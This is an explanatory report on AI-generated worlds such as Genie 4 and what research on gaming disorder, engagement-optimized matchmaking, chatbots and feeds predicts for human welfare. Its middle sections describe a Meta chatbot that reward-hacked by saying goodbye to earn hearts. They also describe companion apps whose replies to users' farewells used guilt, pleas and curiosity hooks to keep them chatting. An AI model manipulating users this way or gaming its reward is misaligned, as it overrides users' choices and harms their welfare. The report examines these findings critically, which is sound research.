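# AI-generated worlds optimized for engagement: what the evidence on compulsive gaming and time use predicts for human welfare

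## Generated worlds, engagement and the claim to be tested

A generated world is an interactive environment that an AI model produces while the user moves through it and changes it. The model does this without scenery drawn in advance by an artist or rules written by a programmer. The user describes a setting in words or supplies a picture, then walks, flies or drives through the world as the model draws each new view.

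Some researchers expect systems of this kind to compete strongly for people's time. A company could adjust each world to the person inside it and reward the system for keeping that person there. The concern is that users would gradually spend less time on things they would, on reflection, rather do. Nobody has yet observed this with generated worlds, which are too new. Video games are the most similar technology with a long research record, so most of the evidence comes from studies of gaming and time use.

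### From a prompt to a moving scene

Every generated world runs on a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will look and behave next, given what has happened and what the user does. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, compares it with a language model, except that it predicts how space, time and gravity will play out in a scene instead of predicting the next word.

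The process is a loop. The user types a description, and the model produces an opening frame. The user presses a key, say to turn left. The model takes in the recent frames, the key press and the description, and predicts a plausible next frame, here the same scene from a slightly different angle. That frame joins the history, the user acts again, and the loop repeats many times a second. In symbols, the model draws each new frame from a probability distribution

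p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>t−k</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, c)

where the x's are frames, a<sub>t</sub> is the user's latest action, c is the description and k is how many frames back the model can look. If the user types "start a thunderstorm" halfway through, c changes and the later frames follow from the new description. Developers train such a model on large amounts of video, adjusting it until its predicted frames resemble the ones that really came next.

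How consistent a generated world stays depends a lot on k. The programmer Willison (2024) described Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft that built each frame from the previous one. When a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the picture no longer showed the landscape, so the model made up a new one. Later models use more of their earlier output. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) announced in 2025, could draw on up to a minute of it, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, so a user could leave a place and find it again. It was also the first in its series to respond live. With Genie 2, users had to enter their whole sequence of moves before the model generated anything, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge explained.

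### What Genie 4 can do, and where it breaks

Google DeepMind announced its current world model, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Gangwar reported that it could at the time keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Users could change the weather, move the camera and add people or objects by typing. Genie 4 was also Google's first real-time world model with sound. It generated background noise without instructions, as well as dialogue that changed with the scene. A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, broke requests for complicated events into steps, monitored the frames as they appeared and revised the steps if the user intervened. Only Google's trusted testers had access.

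Three weeks later, on November 18, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced the release of Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, in *Genie 4 is now available*. AI Pro subscribers could join a waitlist (AlternativeTo, *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users*, 2026). The same update added an agent that helps users design worlds through conversation and a gallery of other users' worlds. It also extended sessions in the older Genie 3 to three minutes and allowed them to link one world to the next.

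Genie 4 still has severe limits. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction, less than the two minutes in the October press. The two figures may measure different things (how long a session runs, how long a scene could hold together), but either way a visit is short. Google DeepMind also concedes that objects and details drift during a session, that written text is often illegible, and that scenes with several independent characters remain hard to model. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected errors that viewers had spotted in Google's own demonstration clips: a castle tower that turns from square to round, and a motorcyclist who starts bareheaded and acquires a helmet. These are casual observations, but anyone can check them against the footage. The loop described above causes these inconsistencies.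 An ordinary game engine stores the fact that a door is locked, so the door stays locked when the player walks away, whereas Genie 4 has to generate the door again.

This matters for time use as well as for realism. Much of what keeps people in existing games for months is stored state, such as a character they built up, a collection, or a standing among friends. A world that lasts a minute or two and doesn't preserve its own towers can't yet provide any of these.

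So far as companies have disclosed, no public product yet combines a generated world, tuning to the individual user and an engagement objective. Genie 4 supplies the generated world. Its characters can speak directly with the user, and one of Google DeepMind's sample prompts describes a ski run with coin-like targets to collect, so game-like features are already possible. But the company mentions neither a system that learns a user's tastes from past sessions nor any reward for time spent. That omission is weak evidence that Genie 4 lacks them, but a product that stops after a minute or so would be an odd choice for anyone trying to hold people's attention.

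The missing pieces already exist in other products. Companies have tuned video and social media feeds to individuals and maximized engagement for years. Training a world model only to predict frames does not reward it for keeping users longer, so an engagement objective would have to enter somewhere else. Given Genie 4's design, a company could train the directing agent to choose events that keep users in the scene, or rank the gallery by how long each user will probably play.

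### Engagement, and when it becomes capture

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as minutes per session, return visits or messages sent. Companies can record it for every user at almost no cost, and it tends to rise and fall with revenue. It is much harder to measure whether that use benefits the user. Engagement therefore often serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimize a system for in place of what they or their users want.

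Time spent can work well as a proxy for a long time, because people generally spend longer with things they enjoy, and a team trying to raise minutes may begin by fixing whatever is dull or broken. But there are other ways to raise minutes. The think tank report *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by CFG, describes design features that mix a steady flow of new material with unpredictable rewards, which encourages people to keep checking and to stay longer. An optimization process that counts only minutes does not distinguish time people welcome from time they regret.

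Engagement capture is use beyond what the user would choose on reflection, caused by a system's optimization and harmful to the user's welfare. Suppose a woman would, on reflection, choose to play for an hour each evening. With an ordinary game she plays for an hour. With an optimized one she plays for ninety minutes, sleeps badly and wishes she had stopped, so the extra half hour is capture. If she had already been playing the ordinary game for ninety minutes, the excess would be a lapse of self-control that optimization did not cause. If she plays the optimized game for ninety minutes and is content with that afterward, the extra half hour is not capture, because she has found a game she likes better.

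A rise in hours is never enough to show capture. An investigator also needs to know why the hours rose, what the user would have chosen on reflection, and what the user lost by spending the extra time. Hardly any study measures all of this, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of research.

### Two diagnoses of excessive play

Most research on harmful gaming measures a disorder, which is narrower than capture. Two definitions are the most widely used. The American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-5) in 2013, as a condition that needed further study. The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which took effect in 2022.

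| | Gaming disorder (ICD-11) | Internet gaming disorder (DSM-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Full diagnosis | Provisional |
| Control | Impaired control over gaming: required | Failed attempts to cut down: one of nine criteria |
| Other interests | Gaming takes priority over other interests and daily activities: required | Loss of interest in earlier hobbies: one of nine |
| Persistence | Gaming continues or escalates despite harm: required | Gaming continues despite known psychological or social problems: one of nine |
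| Damage | Significant impairment in family, social, school, work or other important areas: required | A relationship, job or educational chance lost or put at risk: one of nine |
| Further signs | None | Preoccupation; withdrawal symptoms; a need for ever more time; deceiving others about the amount; gaming to escape a low mood |
| Threshold | Every requirement | Any five of the nine |
| Period | Normally 12 months, less if severe | Within 12 months |

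The ICD-11 definition counts fewer people because it requires criteria that are optional in the DSM-5. Someone can meet five DSM-5 criteria by thinking about games constantly, feeling irritable without them, wanting longer sessions, playing to lift a bad mood and hiding the hours from a parent, yet still be passing exams and able to stop. Nine criteria allow 256 combinations of five or more, and only 31 include the DSM-5's nearest equivalents of all four ICD-11 requirements. These counts show how much looser the DSM-5 rule is, though they don't estimate how many people qualify, because symptoms cluster. The DSM-5 also requires clinically significant impairment or distress, but many survey questionnaires omit that judgment and just count ticked items, which is one reason published prevalence estimates differ so much.

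Neither manual has an entry for overuse of AI. A generated world would presumably fall under gaming if it had goals and scores, but might not if people only wandered through it. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) acknowledges that generative AI is not formally recognized as addictive and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use". That caution seems right because the products are so new.

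Both diagnoses are also too narrow for the question of capture. A man who loses forty minutes every evening to a game he would rather have switched off, but keeps his job and his friends, probably meets neither definition. Over a year he loses about 243 hours, or six working weeks. If a great many people were in his position, their total loss could exceed that of everyone with a diagnosis, and a survey of gaming disorder would miss nearly all of it. High rates of disorder would not prove capture either, since people gamed compulsively long before any AI system adjusted a game to them.

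### Why this might count as a slow failure of alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Much writing about alignment failure concerns sudden events, such as a system seizing resources or deceiving its operators. In the 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of a gradual failure. Christiano argued that machine learning makes society better at reaching goals it can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, people's reported satisfaction with their lives is easier to measure than whether they are living well. In this account, people gradually lose the ability to steer toward anything they cannot measure, even if no AI system rebels.

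Engagement capture by generated worlds would be a domestic version of this. Each session would satisfy the user at least enough to bring them back. A developer who examined any one evening would find a contented user and nothing to fix. The harm would appear only over many sessions, as friends not seen and skills not learned, and by the time it was large it would have many other possible causes.

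Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent statement of the general problem in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They work at Google Research and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that makes Genie 4. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing narrowly on what users prefer at the moment, with too little attention to later effects. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings of single responses. These ratings can measure whether an answer was pleasant or useful, but not how a thousand such answers affect a person's judgment, friendships, moods or sense of agency, where Denton and colleagues see possible long-term harms.

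Their most useful point for generated worlds comes from the history of recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a feed. Early versions maximized clicks, views and likes. When platforms saw that these signals diverged from users' longer-term interests, they moved to "long-term value", but they mostly measured this by whether users stayed on the platform for months. A longer horizon alone does not solve the problem, because a compulsive user who is still there a year later counts as a success and may even rank as the greatest one.

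The paper synthesizes other people's studies and adds an argument. It concentrates on conversational AI and contains no data on generated worlds. Denton and colleagues treat training methods as one influence among many, and they point out that researchers struggle to attribute long-term outcomes to particular model behaviors when so much else is going on in users' lives. That difficulty could let a real harm go unnoticed, and it could also lead critics to blame AI for a harm that has other sources.

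In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim, specifically about real-time generation. Unlike a feed, which can only select from existing items, a real-time generator can produce something new within seconds of the user's last reaction and adjust it again immediately. They argue that combining this speed with personal tuning and a reward for engagement will cause unprecedented compulsive consumption, with adolescents most at risk. They liken the content to "digital heroin" and call for government controls.

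The mechanism they describe is coherent, but the comparison with heroin claims more than the evidence supports. Their position paper, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reasons from clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscientific work on dopamine to a product that did not exist. Reasoning by analogy cannot show whether faster feedback would produce far more compulsion than a social media feed does, a little more, or mostly boredom once the novelty has gone.

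Few AI researchers have tried to find out. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognitive and mental health, two of them about addiction. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and psychologists publish elsewhere, but this can't fully explain so small a number. One reason Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest is that such harms are hard to see early on. A violent image can be spotted in a single output, while dependence shows up only across many conversations. Google DeepMind's description of its safety work on Genie 4 fits this pattern, reporting evaluations meant to prevent harmful or malicious content without mentioning how long people play.

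### Three claims that evidence can test

The idea of slow failure bundles together several claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Optimizing a system for engagement raises use. Randomized comparisons can test this directly, by giving some users the optimized version and others a plain one. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, and so does whether it lasts beyond the first weeks.
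2. The additional use harms some or many users. "Some" and "many" are quite different findings. A harm confined to a vulnerable few could leave the average untouched, and a small harm to nearly everyone could produce no patients at all.
3. The harm is hard to reverse. For an individual, that means trouble recovering after cutting down or stopping. For a society, it means that habits, friendships and businesses have arranged themselves around the new use, so that stopping alone is costly.

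A slow alignment failure in the full sense requires all of these conditions. If optimization raises use and the use does harm, but people recover within weeks of stopping, the product is bad in a familiar way, and ordinary complaints and competition might deal with it. If use rises and nobody is worse off, there is no failure.

The opposing view predicts that last possibility. People may simply value better entertainment. If generated worlds are more beautiful, more responsive and closer to each person's taste than anything before them, we would expect free adults who know their own minds to spend longer in them. The extra hours must replace something, but that may be television the same people were half watching. Earlier generations had similar worries about novels, radio and comic books. It also seems presumptuous for an outsider to declare someone else's evening wasted. Denton and colleagues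 raise the worry about paternalism themselves, noting that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and that what a user wants now may conflict with what someone else thinks is good for that user.

This view should be the default for most players of most games. It is weakest when people have impaired control, which is what the ICD-11 diagnosis describes, because a choice shows what someone values only if they could have chosen otherwise. Between enthusiasts who have no problems and people with the diagnosis is a large group whose choices are harder to interpret. Researchers can ask these people whether they regret the time they spend, or see whether they accept a limit on their own use when offered one. Both methods are imperfect. For example, people may tell an interviewer that they wish they read more because it sounds respectable, even if they are happy not to. Still,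 the two views predict different outcomes. If people play more only because the entertainment has improved, they should be at least as satisfied with their lives as before and have little interest in tools that limit their play.

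## Company experiments: what happens when a system is optimized for engagement

Technology companies constantly run randomized comparisons, known as A/B tests, on their users, so they are well placed to test the first claim, that optimizing for engagement raises use. But they choose which few tests to publish, so the published results probably favor changes that worked.

### Choosing opponents to keep players

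In online games, matchmaking decides who plays against whom. Most systems pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair contest. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), most of whom worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), questioned that assumption in *EOMM* and proposed choosing the pairings that would keep the most people playing.

They measured engagement through churn, which means that a user stops playing for a set period. The table gives their figures for one of EA's popular games, in which a match can end in a win (W), a loss (L) or a draw (D).

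| Last three results, most recent last | Players who then stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW or DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL or LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

Players who had just won after two losses left about half as often as players who had lost three in a row. More surprisingly, they also left less often than players who had won three in a row. These are raw rates, and people who lose a lot may be less committed to the game for other reasons, so the table doesn't prove that an extra win would have kept any particular player.

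The method turns such figures into a choice of opponents. A statistical model predicts each player's risk of churn after a win, a loss or a draw, given the player's recent record. Skill ratings supply the probability of each result for any two players. Together they give the expected churn of a pair:

c<sub>ij</sub> + c<sub>ji</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>o</sub> Pr(o | μ<sub>i</sub>, μ<sub>j</sub>) × [c(s<sub>i</sub>, o) + c(s<sub>j</sub>, o′)]

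Here c<sub>ij</sub> is the risk that player i churns after facing player j, the μ's are skill ratings, and the s's are the players' recent records and habits. The result is o for player i and o′ for player j, so a win for one is a loss for the other. The software then looks for the set of pairings M, with every player in exactly one pair, that has the lowest total:

M* = arg min<sub>M</sub> Σ<sub>(i,j) ∈ M</sub> (c<sub>ij</sub> + c<sub>ji</sub>)

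Ten players can be paired off in 945 ways, and a few hundred players in vastly more, but a standard algorithm finds the best set of pairs without trying them all.

Suppose a player who has lost two matches in a row meets one who has won two in a row. If the first player wins, their records become LLW and WWL, and their summed churn risk is about 2.6 + 4.9 = 7.5%. If the second player wins, the records are LLL and WWW, and the sum is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8%. Leaving draws aside, expected churn falls as the first player's chance of winning rises, so the optimizer favors pairings likely to end the losing streak.

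With four players, two on losing streaks and two on winning streaks, this also affects who meets whom. Pairing players on the same kind of streak gives a total of 16.3% whoever wins. Pairing each player on a losing streak with one on a winning streak gives 15.0% if both losing streaks end and 17.6% if neither does. The optimizer therefore chooses mixed pairs only when it expects the players on losing streaks to win more than half of those matches. In practice, it would match a good player on a losing streak with a weaker opponent on a winning streak. The winner could not tell that the software had arranged an easy match.

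The published test was a simulation. Chen and colleagues fitted their models to 36.9 million real matches by 1.68 million players, then created pools of 100 to 500 artificial players with records taken from real ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the software paired the players, then simulated the match results and which players quit, defined here as not playing for eight hours. In pools of 200 or more, the optimizer kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than skill-based matching did. With 500 players, it kept 261.2, compared with 259.2 for skill-based matching. In pools of 100, skill-based matching did slightly better. Even a version designed to drive away as many people as possible kept 258.2 of 500, so the choice of opponent had little effect on how many players stayed in this model.

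Chen and colleagues calculate that the advantage would compound to 15% over twenty matches, but this assumes that the advantage stays the same in every match. The test is also circular, because the churn model that guided the pairings also decided which artificial players quit. The simulation shows that the algorithm works if the model correctly predicts whether real players will quit, but it doesn't test those predictions.

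### Live tests in games

Real players respond to whom they face. In early 2024, the publisher Activision gave skill less weight in matchmaking for half of the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into The Bad Place* (Kerr, 2024) reports that those players did not know about the change. Players facing wider skill gaps quit more matches midway and were less likely to return, according to the game's official site (Call of Duty, 2024). The return rate fell for 90% of players, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*.

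Activision published the results in *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), a white paper that supports its existing system, so it had an interest in the outcome. Unusually, the company also asked players about fun. According to Kerr's article, self-reported fun got worse when Activision protected only the weakest quarter of players and loosened the matching for everyone else. Retention and enjoyment seem to have moved together here, as we would expect if people mostly stay because a game is good.

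Publishers can adjust a game's difficulty as well as choose a player's opponents. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), a companion to the matchmaking paper, describes optimizing difficulty continuously, whereas earlier systems waited until a player seemed bored or frustrated. The trade site eTeknix, in *Electronic Arts to Get Rid of Fair Matchmaking in Multiplayer Games*, reported that such adjustments improved engagement by 9% at EA and had no effect on spending, but this is the company's own figure, reported second-hand. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, ran field experiments on difficulty in free games that sell extras. A summary by Columbia Business School advises companies to make games easier for players who are at risk of leaving.

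### Chatbots trained on their users' behavior

A system optimized for engagement has far more options when it uses a language model than when it does matchmaking, because the model can write something new for each user, while matchmaking can only choose among the people waiting. Chai Research, whose app offers artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, was early to try optimizing a language model for engagement, using one that is primitive by today's standards.

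Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, took their training labels from ordinary use instead of paying people to rate replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, learned to predict this label from the conversation so far. The chatbot then drafted four replies at every turn, and the app showed the user only the one that the reward model scored highest.

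This lengthened conversations by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points, with no sign of leveling off at 24 million examples. In a separate test, the company gave new users one of three reward models, or none, and measured retention, the share of users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
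|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The table in Irvine and colleagues' paper doesn't support their summary's claim that the 70% increase in conversation length "translates to" the 30% increase in retention. The version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only about 17%, and the label that lengthened them most raised retention least. People apparently came back more because the chatbot gave fewer replies they disliked than because it kept them talking. That sounds at least partly like an ordinary improvement in quality, but the company didn't check. It assumed from the start that longer conversations and return visits meant that users were enjoying themselves.

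In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used a different signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot to score well on that model and on measures of helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

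The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which seems too favorable a description of the stronger version.

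That version also began ending conversations for no reason. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and when one user typed gibberish, it replied with repeated farewells. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant chat. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only where helpfulness is already high.

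Both companies chose a signal that they associated with people coming back. One company's chatbot had longer conversations, while the other's said goodbye too early and asked half as many follow-up questions. So what a system "optimized for engagement" does to its users depends on the signal chosen. For generated worlds, it may matter more that Meta's gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

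### Feeds and generated advertising

The image-sharing site Pinterest has optimized its recommender system for engagement for years. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe trying to raise long-term retention there. Retention takes weeks to observe and is hard to trace to any one recommendation, so they looked for early behavior that predicted which occasional users would become regular ones. Two good signs were saving images and following a chain from one image to related ones, which they call a "rabbit hole". They then trained the ranking software to favor images likely to lead to such behavior.

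Rewarding deeper sessions on the home feed raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action, such as a save or a search, by only 0.36%, and total time by only 0.10%. For someone who spends half an hour a day on the site, that increase in time is less than two seconds a day.

In one test, the team penalized images that people opened and left within a second, on the theory that these had disappointed them. Average results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among "non-core" users, who used the site differently from its core audience. A half-second cutoff worked better for these users. With separate cutoffs for the two groups, the penalty raised total time by 0.35% in a month-long test, and the number of active users trended upward in both groups.

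Averages and early measurements can both miss harm to a subgroup. Wang and colleagues caught the problem because it affected engagement, which they tracked for each group. If the first version had made some users unhappy but they had kept using the site, the published measurements would not have shown it. Wang and colleagues' "long-term user value" consists of use, and Denton and colleagues criticize this substitution of use for value in recommender systems.

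Pinterest's software ranks images that already exist. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating the material too, in this case video advertisements. One AI component would plan an advertisement around the viewer's history, a second would produce it, a third would check its quality and compliance, and a fourth would revise the plan using signals such as viewing time and purchases. If a viewer swiped away early, the next advertisement would have a faster-paced opening. Because generation is still slow, the paper suggests showing a prepared opening while the system generates the rest from the viewer's reactions. Apart from its commercial purpose, the proposed system is close to an engagement-optimized generated world.

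So far it is only a proposal. Xu and colleagues tested parts of it on 250 pairings of users and products in each of two benchmarks, with no live viewers. An AI judge rated how well the content of the standalone advertisements suited the user, and the score rose from 1.5 to 5.1 out of 10 when the system could use personal data. A higher score doesn't show that anyone would watch longer. Xu and colleagues warn that a closed loop could learn which kinds of persuasion work on each individual, which might become undue influence.

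### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

None of these tests measured whether users wanted to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looks at users who say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which is a fairly clear sign that they want to stop. In three sets of chatbot records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

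For each of six companion apps, the researchers collected 200 replies to farewells. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a stock goodbye, though they call these real farewells. Two people then judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

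The audit can't show that engagement optimization causes this behavior. Chai had published its engagement-trained chatbot two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of training.

In an experiment measuring the effect on users, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The chatbot answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

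| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Protest that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
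| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |

The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but this is measured in messages and from a very small baseline. The reply with the largest effect on time added 82 seconds to the conversation. The experimenters also told participants when to say goodbye, so participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. Still, in about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

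The study is valuable because it examined why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while the enjoyment people expected from continuing stayed at about 57. They stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of engagement capture in the company and companion-app literature, though it lasted only a minute or two, and nobody measured whether it left anyone worse off.

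The last column of the table bears on whether competition would solve the problem. Users might abandon an app that pleads or threatens, but the hint, which held people longest, made them no more inclined to quit the app than a plain goodbye did. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are bad at detecting this tactic. However, users did rate the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but not by enough to put them off the app. Learning to recognize the tactic might help, since De Freitas reported in a webinar a few months earlier, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

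### How far use moved, and what nobody measured

The evidence supports the first claim, that companies can raise use by optimizing for it. In Chai's test, the gain in retention was still growing after thirty days. The size of the effect is less certain, because published figures range from 0.1% at Pinterest to 70% at Chai. Much of that gap comes from the baselines. Chai compared its system with a chatbot that had no engagement training, while Pinterest compared each change with a product that already contained years of optimization, so its results measure only the latest step. A hundred steps of 0.1% would add up to about 10% if none of them canceled out. No company has published a comparison between its current product and a version with all the engagement optimization removed, which would be the most useful evidence for predicting what generated worlds could do.

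These experiments provide almost no evidence for or against the second claim, that the additional use does harm. Activision asked about fun, and De Freitas and colleagues asked about enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger. The other live tests counted sessions, minutes, messages, hearts and returning users. None of them reported whether people slept less, saw less of their friends or later regretted the time.

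This would not be hard to fix. Companies already assign people at random to the two versions in an A/B test, which is the difficult part. If a company sent both groups the same short survey a month later, it could see whether the version that raised use had also made people less satisfied with how they spend their time. The answers would be noisy, and many users would ignore the survey, but Pinterest can detect a change of a tenth of a percent in time spent, so it would have enough users to find even a small effect.

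## Surveys of gaming disorder: how common it is and how often it passes

The company experiments mostly measured use, while surveys of gaming disorder measure harm, such as whether gaming has damaged people's schoolwork, jobs or friendships. These surveys roughly estimate how many people already have serious trouble with ordinary games. Some researchers also survey the same people again later, which helps test the claim that the harm is hard to reverse.

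### Why estimates run from under 2% to about 10%

Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, conclude that gaming disorder or internet gaming disorder affects 6–10% of adolescents and young adults worldwide. One of the meta-analyses they cover, by Stevens and colleagues, pooled 53 studies and put worldwide prevalence at only 3.05%. When Stevens and colleagues kept only the studies with stricter sampling, the estimate fell to 1.96%, with a confidence interval from 0.19% to 17.12%. That range includes almost every published estimate, so the drop doesn't prove that better sampling lowers the rate.

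*Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports a median prevalence of 6.2% across nine meta-analyses. The median is unweighted, so a meta-analysis of 2,236 people counted as much as one of 641,763. Poon and colleagues describe it as a reference point, not a pooled estimate. It represents the result of a typical meta-analysis, which could differ a lot from the share of people who have the disorder.

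Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from whom researchers survey. Surveys of gamers produce higher rates because they leave out people who never play, who cannot have the disorder. Across the three meta-analyses that made this comparison, Poon and colleagues found a median of 8.2% among gamers and 3.1% in the general population. The meta-analysis *Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic* found 10% among undergraduates and 2% in general population samples. Undergraduates' youth may explain part of that gap, but recruitment may also contribute, because undergraduates are easy for university researchers to recruit and people who volunteer for a survey about gaming may be unusually interested in it or worried about it.

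Prevalence also differs by sex. Stevens and colleagues found about 2.5 affected males for every affected female, so a sample with more males will produce a higher figure. The effect of age is less clear. Adolescent samples tended to have higher rates in the same analysis, but Poon and colleagues considered the comparison between adolescents and adults inconclusive because the meta-analyses separated the two groups at different ages.

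When researchers apply two sets of diagnostic criteria to the same people, sampling can't explain a difference in the results. In *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, de Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026) applied both sets to 2,620 young men at a Swiss army recruitment center. Almost all young Swiss men have to attend, whether or not they later serve, and 96% of those eligible agreed to take part. Of the participants, 3.83% met the DSM-5 criteria for the disorder and 2.48% met the ICD-11 criteria.

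The ICD-11 group was smaller than the DSM-5 group (63 men against 95), but it was not simply a more severe subset, because only 30 men met both definitions. That is fewer than a quarter of the 128 men who met at least one. A man can meet the ICD-11 definition without meeting the DSM-5 one. If he can't cut down, has dropped his other interests and keeps playing despite the harm, he has all three core ICD-11 symptoms but only three of the five criteria the DSM-5 requires. De Ternay and colleagues classified the men by these symptoms alone, without a separate test for impairment, so both percentages may be too high.

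The gap between the two definitions was wider in Singapore. Chew, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore*, gave 1,008 gamers aged 18 to 40 a questionnaire for each definition. Prevalence was 10.3% by the DSM-5 and 5.0% by the ICD-11. The most commonly met DSM-5 criterion was playing to relieve a bad mood. The ICD-11 does not include this criterion, and many players without gaming problems also meet it.

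Roughly 2–4% seems a reasonable working range for the prevalence of gaming disorder in a general population. Figures near 10% are mostly for young people or gamers, usually under the looser definition.

### Six years of German adolescents

A single survey can't distinguish a lasting disorder from a temporary problem. *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder* (Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) used six survey waves from 2019 to 2024, with 3,358 German adolescents in total. A polling institute recruited the families from a large online panel and added new ones each year to replace those who left. Just over half the adolescents took part more than once, but only 131 completed all six waves. The study estimated prevalence among those aged 10 to 17 and followed some participants to age 23.

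The questionnaire, which applies the ICD-11 definition, has four items on symptoms, such as playing longer than planned, and five on consequences, such as worse grades. Each item scores from 0 for strong disagreement to 4 for strong agreement. In the study, adolescents count as having the disorder if they score more than 9 of 16 points for symptoms and more than 5 of 20 for consequences, and if the problems lasted for long periods or occurred almost daily over the year.

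By this measure, prevalence rose from 2.9% in 2019 to 6.5% in 2023, then fell to 3.9% in 2024. Incidence, the share of unaffected adolescents who had developed the disorder by the next wave, rose from 1.7% between the first two waves to 3.9% between the third and fourth, and was 2.6% between the last two. Persistence, the share of affected adolescents who still had the disorder at the next wave, fell from 36.2% to around 31%, where it stayed for several years, and ended at 22.7%.

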